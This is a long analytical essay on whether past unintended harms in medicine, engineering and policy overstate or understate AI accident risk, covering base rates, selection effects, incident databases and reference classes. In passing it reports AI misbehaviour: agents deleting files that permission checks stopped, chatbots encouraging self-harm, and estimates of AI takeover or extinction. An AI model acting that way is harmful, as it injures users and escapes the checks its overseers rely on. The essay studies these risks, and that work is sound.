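# Do past cases of unintended harm overstate or understate the risk of AI accidents?

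## What does it mean for past harms to overstate or understate AI accident risk?

Unintended harm is harm that a person or system causes without intending to. It is common in the history of medicine, engineering and public policy. People who worry about artificial intelligence often cite that history to argue that a machine that tries to help will also make things worse, since careful, well-meaning humans have done so so often. The usual reply is that the machine will predict the consequences of its actions better than those humans did. Both sides treat the past as evidence about AI, but they disagree about whether it overstates or understates the risk.

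Irrigation schemes bring water to dry farmland, but, as Wikipedia's *Unintended consequences* notes, they can also spread waterborne diseases such as schistosomiasis. This is an infection with parasitic worms that develop inside freshwater snails, and canals suit the snails. A single project is enough to make people living beside it ill, and a planner who knew about the snails could have predicted this.

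Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as refrigerator coolants to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable, which made refrigerators safer to have at home. Over the following decades, the gas that leaked out thinned the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The geophysicist Henry Pollack, whom the encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* cites, counts the ozone hole among society's "inadvertent experiments". The damage from any one refrigerator was too small to measure, but hundreds of millions of them together did measurable harm. Nobody had recognized the danger until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the mechanism in 1974.

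### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the subject its modern form in a 1936 paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". An unanticipated consequence is an effect, good or bad, that the person acting did not expect. Merton offered five reasons why people who act with a clear purpose still get results they did not foresee. They may lack the relevant knowledge. They may reason badly, for instance by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the intended result so much that they never consider other effects, or feel bound by their values to act whatever follows. Finally, a public prediction can change the behavior it describes. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which helped spur the labor organizing that made the forecast less true.

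Harm can be unintended but still anticipated, although later writers, including Merton, came to use "unintended" and "unanticipated" as if they meant the same. A doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects expects them but does not intend them, and judges that the cure is worth it. If the patient then suffers, that is iatrogenic harm, meaning harm from medical treatment or, more broadly, from any attempt to help.

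The distinction matters here because better foresight can prevent only the harms that somebody failed to foresee. China's one-child policy, for example, contributed to a ratio of 118 boys born for every 100 girls in 2010. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who studied how the policy came about, reported in 2008 that officials had foreseen the problem, gone ahead anyway, and kept the subject out of public debate, so a better forecast would probably have changed little. Social scientists nonetheless often describe the missing girls as an unforeseen result.

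*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a precedent for AI, although the aircraft used no machine learning. Boeing developed and tested it under extreme time pressure to compete with an Airbus model, and the haste led to two crashes and hundreds of deaths. This is closer to Merton's actor who wants the result too much than to plain ignorance. Anyone drawing a lesson about AI from a list of historical harms therefore first needs to separate failures of prediction from failures of priorities in people who knew or could have known.

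### What counts as an AI accident

A competence failure occurs when a system pursues an acceptable goal but causes harm because it misjudges facts, effects or instructions. AI accident risk is the expected harm from competence failures of AI systems. It excludes both harm that the system causes deliberately and misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with the system.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a related idea in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They call an output a "mistake" if the system did not know that it would lead to harm the developer did not intend. Their example is an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions with software or machines, not only answers questions) that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a blackout. They count the system as knowing if the reason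 for the harm lies anywhere in the system or its training, even in a form the system could not put into words, and they class such cases as misalignment. A joke about death told to someone at a funeral is a mistake if the person has not mentioned the funeral, because that fact lay outside the system. A lending model that marks down minority applicants is misaligned in their scheme, but it would still be a competence failure in the sense above if its goal was to predict repayment and it predicted badly for some people.

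Their scheme also treats slow harms separately. A mistake comes from a short sequence of outputs, while a "structural risk" is harm that many actors build up over years, with no single one at fault. This boundary is reasonable for deciding which engineers should work on what, but a low estimate of "mistakes" is only partly reassuring, because it would leave out harms like the ozone hole, one of the best-known precedents for well-meant harm.

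### The foresight claim and the surprise claim

At full strength, the case that history overstates the risk runs like this:

1. Most well-meant harms of the past happened because people knew too little or reasoned badly about what they knew.
2. Advanced AI systems will know far more than any person, and will be able to try a plan in simulation before carrying it out.
3. A system that is trying to help, and that foresees a harm, will choose another plan.
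4. So harmful surprises will be rare when such systems act.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern computer vision, holds a conditional version of this claim, which we can call the foresight claim. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he complained in an April 2026 lecture that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and said that acting this way "might be dangerous". His remedy is a world model, a component that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. An agent with a good world model can compare several plans before choosing one. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build such models, so he has a stake in the answer. The company promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". It also says its models ignore unpredictable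 details in sensor data. This is sensible engineering, but if a side effect depended on one of those details, the agent would not foresee it while planning.

Shah and colleagues argue that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so much of the solution is to make AI systems more capable. They also expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and conclude that severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. But by "severe" they mean large enough to significantly harm humanity, and they grant that human mistakes rarely cause such harm partly because the bar is so high. Their ranking therefore doesn't show how many ordinary accidents there will be. More capable systems can also still lack information. Medical staff, for example, often pass on important facts only in conversation, and a system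 that has only the digital records will lack those facts however capable it is.

Neither LeCun nor the DeepMind group defends the whole chain. People discussing very advanced AI often assume the last step, that better prediction would make harmful surprises rare, but they seldom argue for it in detail.

The opposing case, the surprise claim, has more steps:

1. A system learns to predict from situations that have already occurred, or that its developers thought to simulate.
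2. People will give capable systems new problems, and the systems' own actions will change the conditions they work in. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use, will therefore be routine.
3. Safety checks cover the hazards that somebody thought to list.
4. AI systems can act faster than people can step in, and many copies of one system can act at once.
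5. So harms that nobody listed will keep occurring, and some will spread widely before anyone stops them.

Arnold and Toner state most of this explicitly. They expect AI to be pervasive in a way that space shuttles and nuclear plants never were, and they argue that once systems are common enough and meet enough different conditions, even the rarest malfunctions are bound to occur. In one of their invented scenarios, a fleet of driverless taxis uses software that brakes for human faces. The engineers test it by stepping in front of the cars, and it works. Then ads for a concert tour put a singer's face on the side of city buses, and taxis across the country start stopping short in traffic. Arnold and Toner add that better models may not fix the problem, because companies may already have deployed the earlier, worse models at massive scale, and old software can stay in use for decades.

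*TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI (Critch and Russell, 2023), has one category for large, well-intentioned interventions that go wrong and another for effects that turn out bigger than the developers expected. Its precedent for the speed of such harm is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market in minutes. Luckily, people were able to reverse the damage afterward, which they could not have done with, say, a chemical release.

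Some experimental evidence also supports a narrower point. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each, and split the errors into bias, where a model goes wrong in the same way every time, and variance, where it goes wrong differently from run to run. The longer the models reasoned and the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Errors that change from run to run are hard to list in advance, but a larger share of variance doesn't mean more errors. Larger models made fewer errors overall, even where their remaining errors were less consistent, so the result is evidence of what accidents will look like but little evidence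 of how many there will be.

The foresight claim has the more obvious weak point, its opening premise. Ignorance and error are only two of Merton's five reasons, and the 737 MAX and the one-child policy fit the others better. A defender could answer that an AI system has no career or quarterly results to protect. That is fair, but people will still decide where to deploy the system and how long to test it. The surprise claim is weakest on how often surprises will occur. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner, whose work Santa Clara University's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* summarizes, argued that features such as complexity make it impossible to fully understand any real system. If so, some surprises will always remain, but they may still be rare. Engineers do not fully understand the air around a wing either, and airliners seldom crash.

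### Risk per action and total risk

Much of the disagreement goes away once the two sides say what they are counting. Total harm from accidents is the product of four terms:

**total harm = number of actions × chance of an unexpected harmful effect per action × chance it is not caught in time × average severity**

The chance of not catching an effect applies only to effects that occur, and the severity is an average over those that nobody catches. With these definitions, the formula gives the expected total harm for any technology. The foresight claim is mainly about the chance of an effect per action. The surprise claim is partly about that chance too, but it also depends heavily on the number of actions and the chance that nobody reacts in time.

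Suppose people now do a task a million times a year, and AI systems that are one-tenth as likely to cause unexpected harm each time take it over. Because the systems are cheap and fast, they do the task a thousand times as often. These figures are invented.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Chance of an unexpected harmful effect per action | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
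| Unexpected harmful effects | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance that nobody catches it in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Harmful effects not caught | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average severity | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total harm per year | $500,000 | $50 million |

If AI systems were ten times safer per action than humans but took a thousand times as many actions, they would cause a hundred times as much total harm. Past harm caused by humans would then overstate the risk per action and understate the total risk.

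The other two terms could change the result just as much. If the systems work so fast that half of the harmful effects go uncaught, total harm is 500 times the old level. If automated monitoring catches all but one in a thousand, total harm falls back to $500,000. The thousandfold rise in the number of actions is also doubtful. Where an AI system only replaces a person, as when it drives a car that somebody would have driven anyway, the number of actions hardly changes, so the gain in safety per action reduces total harm proportionally.

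The terms are also not always independent. Critch and Russell imagine a bot that persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. One person would have a pleasant walk, but if a million copies of the bot persuaded a million people, the park would be terribly crowded. The number of actions changes the severity of each one, much as it did with refrigerators. Copies can also fail together. A thousand systems that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year will average one failure a year whether or not their faults are linked. But if they all share the same flaw, that average could consist of 999 years with no failures and one in which every system fails, so a long record without failures would be poor evidence of safety.

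Which figure matters depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between a human and an AI system for one task should look at the risk per action. An insurer or a regulator has to consider the total harm, although that figure leaves out benefits. In the invented example, a thousand times as much work also gets done. News of accidents isn't enough to work out either figure. If reported AI accidents double in a year while the number of actions grows tenfold, each action is one-fifth as likely to cause an accident, but twice as many people have been hurt.

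## Which past harms are remembered, and which way does that tilt the record?

Estimating risk from history requires a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a defined group of past cases. Collections of unintended harms don't provide one because their compilers seldom include harmless cases, such as canals that made nobody ill. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people notice or write up some cases more readily than others. Deciding which group of cases to count is a separate problem.

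Suppose people carry out 1,000 interventions and 50 of them do harm, a true rate of 5%. Historians and journalists write up 80% of the harmful ones, which makes 40 cases, and 2% of the 950 harmless ones, which makes 19. Someone who reads all 59 accounts will find harm in 40, or 68%. A reader who knew that writers were 40 times as likely to cover a harmful case could recover the true rate by dividing the odds of 40 to 19 by 40, which gives 1 to 19, or 5%. But readers seldom know how much more likely writers are to cover harmful cases, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If writers were only ten times as likely to cover a harmful case, the same 59 accounts would imply a true rate of 17%.

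The invented record also leaves out ten harmful interventions. It therefore overstates the risk per action while understating the number of harms.

### Why the past looks worse than it was

Failures get more attention than successes. When a bridge falls, the government holds an inquiry and engineers study the report for decades, but no one holds an inquiry into a bridge that stands for another year. The more dramatic a kind of harm is, the more the written record overstates how often it happens.

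Hindsight then distorts the cases that do get written up. In January 1976, a new flu strain similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when health officials suspended the program because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was appearing more often among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and the press accused the government of incompetence.

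Hindsight makes the program look like a worse bet than it was in 1976, because the warning signs are now easy to find. A study of six volunteers and another of monkeys had suggested that the virus was mild, and one adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. But Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, point out that the outbreak fitted three widely held theories about flu, and that nobody could have known whether the virus would return. Hindsight also makes the harm look easy to avoid. This makes the foresight claim look stronger than it is, since a system with better predictions would seem sure to have chosen another plan.

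People who write about unintended harm also tend to leave out unexpected benefits, although Merton's definition covers both. The swine flu program led to a national system for disease surveillance and to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome, and doctors learned from it how to adjust vaccine doses by age. None of this helped the people the vaccine injured, but leaving it out makes the program's net effect look worse. Hansen and Tickner had a reason to look for such benefits, because they argue that even mistaken precautions can produce them, but most historians of a fiasco have no such reason.

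### Harms that nobody traced

Other selection effects make the past look safer. Chlorofluorocarbons had been in use for more than forty years before Molina and Rowland worked out that they could damage the ozone layer. In 1970, a historian listing the successes and failures of chemistry would have put them among the successes. Any such list is least reliable for recent technologies, because their slow harms have had the least time to appear.

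Some harms are never traced to their cause. Officials caught the link between the swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome partly because the disease is so rare. It struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. If the vaccine had instead caused the same number of extra heart attacks, probably nobody would have noticed, because heart attacks are so common.

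In the invented example, suppose that another 50 of the 950 apparently harmless interventions did slow harm that nobody connected with them. The true rate of harm doubles from 5% to 10%, but the written record still shows harm in 68% of cases. To find the missing harms, researchers would need evidence from outside the record, such as a comparison of people who had the treatment with people who did not.

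Written history probably overstates the rate of sudden, visible accidents and understates slow damage spread over many people. These biases don't simply cancel out, because they affect different kinds of harm.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation say that campaigners remember the warnings that came true and forget the ones that led governments to restrict something harmless. The European Environment Agency's first collection of case studies, in 2001, had this gap, as every case in it was a warning that people had ignored. The editors had invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution, but got none they considered suitable.

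Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for such examples, and the 2013 chapter builds on their work. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 alleged cases. Most came from a few authors critical of regulation.

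A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The researchers looked for this evidence first in reviews by international scientific bodies, then in national reviews, and then in individual studies.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
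| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three genuine cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 because officials expected a crop disease to return. The 28 real risks include global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, which two 1990s books treated as overblown. So the critics' lists were poor evidence of needless regulation.

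Critics can find plenty to object to in how the cases are sorted. They complain about heavy regulation of minor risks as well as regulation of imaginary ones, but the definition covers only the imaginary ones. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged sensitive forests at high elevations in the eastern United States, though most forests showed no such damage. The definition doesn't address whether the controls were worth their cost. It also leaves out alarms that do harm without leading to regulation. No government withdrew the MMR vaccine, but the scare led British parents to vaccinate fewer children.

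The largest category, the 32 undecided cases, is the hardest to interpret. A case stays undecided until scientists are confident that there is no harm, and they rarely reach that point. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. The published figure is 4 false alarms in 88 cases, or under 5%. If all the undecided cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41%. If only the genuine false alarms and the real risks are counted, the share is 4 of 32, or about 13%.

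Hansen and Tickner admit that such judgments are partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could sort it again. But their evidence can't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. Critics picked the cases on one list, and the agency's editors picked those on the other. Nobody counted all the warnings, so we don't know what share were false.

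### Catastrophes with no survivors

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who estimate the risk of such events from history will therefore underestimate it. Their example is a volcanic eruption large enough to threaten the human species. Suppose such an eruption has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in a given period, and humans have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it.

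Now picture 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on 50. That leaves 550 planets with anyone to look back, and only 50 of those have an eruption in their past, or 1 in 11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past is

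**PQ / (1 − P + PQ)**

As Q approaches zero, the ratio of P to this share grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply the argument mainly to natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions, that scientists study through traces left on Earth.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The figure of 5.5 is the number of eruptions survivors would see if the true chance were 1 in 2. But real people know how many eruptions there were and want to work out the chance. Thomas argues that, for them, life's long survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, and that this evidence exactly cancels the distortion.

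Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They consider two theories, one that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 and the other that it is 1 in 11.

| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
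| Both happen | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow, because survivors tend to see too few eruptions. But survivors also have the evidence in the first row, which is much stronger. A Martian watching Earth from a safe distance would get the same 72 to 1, so it makes no difference that people on Earth could not have observed their own extinction.

Ordinary survivorship bias differs in how the sample is selected. In one of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher picked people who were still alive. If the researcher had chosen ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence. The remaining dispute is over how people should reason when the number of observers itself depends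 on what happened. Thomas expects disagreement on this, but the reply looks stronger than the original argument.

This dispute matters little for AI accidents. The unintended harms in medicine, engineering and public policy that people cite as precedents did not come close to killing everyone, so the anthropic shadow could not have kept many similar cases out of the record. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence about the risk from advanced AI, which did not exist for almost all of that time.

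### Counting AI accidents without counting uses

The written record of AI accidents has the same gap as the older histories. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which contributors and editors build mostly from news reports. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. But AI use also grew. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Dividing each year's incidents by the midpoint of that year's user range gives a rate of about 1.1 incidents per million weekly users in 2024 and 0.6 in 2025. The comparison is crude because the database also covers robots, facial recognition and much else unrelated to ChatGPT.

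The count also depends on what the editors have been working on. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database gained 148 entries from May through July 2026, bringing it to Incident 1618. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because the editor, Daniel Atherton, noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backward through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. Many of the 148 also aren't accidents in the sense used here, since 64 are scams, political influence operations or fake sexual images, and most of those are misuse.

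The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that collects news automatically and lists about 18,900 incidents and hazards. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The OECD says that incidents have nonetheless fallen as a share of all AI news. But AI news is not a useful denominator, because the share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

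Self-driving cars allow a direct check on the AI Incident Database. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those collision reports with the database's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The companies reported between 1 and 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in 54% of months. The two series barely moved together (correlation 0.123). The database's raw incident count was flat, and its incidents per mile driven fell, but the decline was small enough to be chance (p = 0.274).

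Most AI systems have no equivalent of a mileage report, so researchers have to estimate use from limited data. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, counting a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database they found two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. Using OpenAI's own figures on its users and its models' answers, they estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, or 1.7 times. They also estimated that all conversations of this kind tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%.

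The estimate required assuming that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the modeled chance that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen was only 59%. Even so, the database had missed nearly all of the harm. It also overstated the growth, since its count rose much faster than the estimated harm.

The gaps in these databases can make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. *The Agent Incident Registry*, a 2026 catalog of failures by AI agents, notes that people seldom report the controls that worked, so a reader learns about the agent that deleted files but not about the many that a permission check stopped. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that aviation has a mature, confidential system for reporting near misses, while healthcare AI and content moderation have nothing so standardized. Without such reports, nobody can distinguish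 a system that rarely fails from one whose failures people usually catch.

Slow harms are missing from the record because nothing happens on a particular day for a journalist to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence on a chatbot as an example. Incidents outside the English-speaking world and at smaller companies are also likely to go unrecorded, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

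The trend might still be informative if these gaps stayed the same from year to year. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to measure incidents relative to use for insurers, describes two ways they could change. Public interest in AI leads to more reports even if the systems are no worse, and as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering failures that would once have made the news.

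New laws will only partly fill the gaps in the public record. Under the EU's AI Act, companies report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act doesn't require anyone to pool or publish the reports. California's frontier AI law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious incidents, and it doesn't require public disclosure either. Even complete incident reports would not show how often people used the systems safely. California's rule for self-driving cars is unusual because it requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven.

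## Which past cases are the right comparison for AI?

Even a complete record of past harms would not give a single base rate for AI accidents, because someone has to decide which past cases to count. The group they choose is called the reference class. The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many groups, which can give different rates.

Insurers choose comparison groups every day. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city, then narrow the group by age or type of car.

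| Reference class | Drivers | Had an accident last year | Base rate | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the city | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Drivers under 21 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 6% to 15% |
| Drivers under 21 with the same sports car | 4 | 1 | 25% | 1% to 81% |

A 20-year-old with that sports car most resembles the four people in the last row, but four are too few to support an estimate. In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here is drivers under 21. But often more than one class fits his rule. If the city also had good records on 300 owners of that car, and only 3% of them had accidents, the rule wouldn't settle whether to use the driver's age or the car.

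Even events that look unique belong to several categories. As of 2015, no country had left the euro. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, pointed out that a Greek exit would still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency.

### Why forecasters start with base rates

The alternative to using past cases is to imagine how things might go with AI and judge how likely that is. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that equally skilled people usually make more realistic estimates from similar past cases than this way. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) cites them, along with Tetlock's finding that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

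One reason is that stories are too specific. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes this point in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* and adds that stories tend to have short, simple chains of causes, while real disasters usually have several causes at once. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 33% chance of coming true, though each added detail may make it feel more likely.

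Stories can also make a risk look too small, because they cover only the routes to harm that somebody imagined. A base rate counts harm by every route, including ones nobody foresaw. An engineer in 1930 who listed every way a refrigerator could hurt someone would not have thought of damage to the ozone layer. A good base rate for harm from new industrial chemicals would have allowed for such surprises.

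Base rates are unreliable when the reference class has too few cases or when something that affects the outcome has changed. In Steinhardt's data, nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century each killed at least 0.1% of the world's population, and only one did in the second half. He thinks better food production and storage plausibly explain part of the drop. A forecaster in 1950 who relied on the old rate would have expected far too many famines of that size.

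### Base rates for catastrophe

Steinhardt collected death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters, and divided each by the world population at the time. Since 1500, eleven events have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of one each year. Events that killed 10% were about one-tenth as frequent, or a 0.2% chance each year. At those rates, there is about a 40% chance of at least one event of the 1% size in the next 25 years, and about a 5% chance of at least one of the 10% size. The count jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because people kept better records, so the true rates may be higher.

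None of the eleven catastrophes was caused by a technology malfunctioning. Steinhardt concludes that being a new technology cannot by itself put AI far above the base rate, since people have introduced many technologies without such a catastrophe. Many of the actual causes were organisms that copied themselves, such as germs, or groups of people who coordinated to take land or power. AI systems can copy themselves and can learn to coordinate, so he considers AI more worrying than most inventions. Whether this history is reassuring or alarming depends on whether AI is more like steam engines or smallpox.

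Freitas-Groff tried to cover all the plausible classes. He wanted a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system better than people at most intellectual tasks, causes human extinction. These are some of his figures for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species living alongside a new, far more capable one | Species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
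| Inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | One system killing everyone | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids | Human extinction | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The averages in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03% and 4%.

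Some of these numbers depend more on the method than on history. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the rate for inventions comes from a standard formula for events that have not happened yet. It adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate is

**0.5 / (n + 1)**

The formula gives about 6% for seven harmless inventions and 0.6% for 81. These results are close to the range in the table. Another common version of the formula, which adds one whole imaginary case of each kind, nearly doubles both results. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this starting assumption.

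The result also depends on the kind of average used. The ordinary average of the product figures is 2.3%. The geometric average, which multiplies the figures and takes a root, is 0.06% because it gives more weight to very low figures. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and it contains at least one slip, since his geometric average for existing AI systems is higher than the highest figure that went into it.

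He also estimated that AGI might come to control 5% to 60% of humanity's resources, with averages of 16% to 26%. Many of these figures are shares, such as the proportion of land that humans use, so they don't measure the chance of a takeover.

Both projects concern catastrophe, and neither can show how often AI systems will cause ordinary accidents. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide but do not appear in Steinhardt's data, which covers separate events. His list also includes both wars, in which people meant to kill, and famines that governments made worse through bad policy. Only the famines resemble unintended harm. Freitas-Groff's closest category to everyday accidents is product defects, which combines recalled cars, withdrawn drugs, recalled meat and the US standard for acceptable cancer risk. The cancer standard is a legal limit rather than a record of past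 events.

### Is AI too new to compare with anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no suitable reference class exists for existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. A base rate is reliable only if the past cases and the new one are produced in similar ways. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is accurate enough for insurance. Political events are harder to predict from past cases, and human extinction caused by AI is unlike anything on record. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

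Some argue that people are guessing if they have neither a set of comparable past cases nor a reliable theory. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterward, the median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

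Freitas-Groff had already answered a version of this objection, which forecasters call "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps countering with its favorite class. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. People who expect extinction, for example, have to rely heavily on the comparison with what humans did to other animals. This is a fair defense of comparing classes, but a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is too wide to guide most decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments should not treat a number from that range as a measurement.

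Their argument is much weaker for accidents. They grant that no reference class is ever clearly correct and that some are just more suitable than others. A scheduling program that books the wrong appointment makes a mistake that clerks and older programs have made many times, so a forecaster has relevant cases to count.

The anonymous blog essay *But AI is Different* (2026) criticizes the habit of exempting AI from historical precedent. The author complains that whenever someone cites history to suggest that the risk is low, others reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would be different. If people point out that new technologies usually run into bottlenecks, they are told that a superintelligence will find a way around them. Nobody can test this reply, because the system doesn't exist and those defending the reply can assume whatever properties their argument needs. The author adds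 that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so abstract arguments about an unprecedented system deserve even less confidence.

A commenter that identified itself as an AI agent called Luci, and admitted a stake in the matter, replied that if the evidence is too thin to show that AI is different, it is also too thin to show that AI is the same. Luci argued that such wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when the worst outcomes are so bad. Another commenter argued that although electricity and television never automated all intellectual work, this is weak evidence about whether AI will, because AI has a much clearer way of doing so.

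Both replies are reasonable, but some claims that AI is different can be tested. For example, engineers can check today whether copies of an AI system make the same mistake at the same time. The claim that a future system will foresee every side effect cannot be checked now unless its proponents also say what today's systems should already be getting better at. Both the foresight claim and the surprise claim imply that the human record does not apply to AI, the first because AI will predict better and the second because it acts faster and in more places. Each claim needs evidence for the difference it relies on.

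### AI as a normal technology

Although Narayanan and Kapoor reject using base rates to estimate the risk of extinction, they think history is a good guide to AI's effects on society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they group AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect its economic and social effects to be large but to take decades, because it takes time for companies to build products and for people to change how they work.

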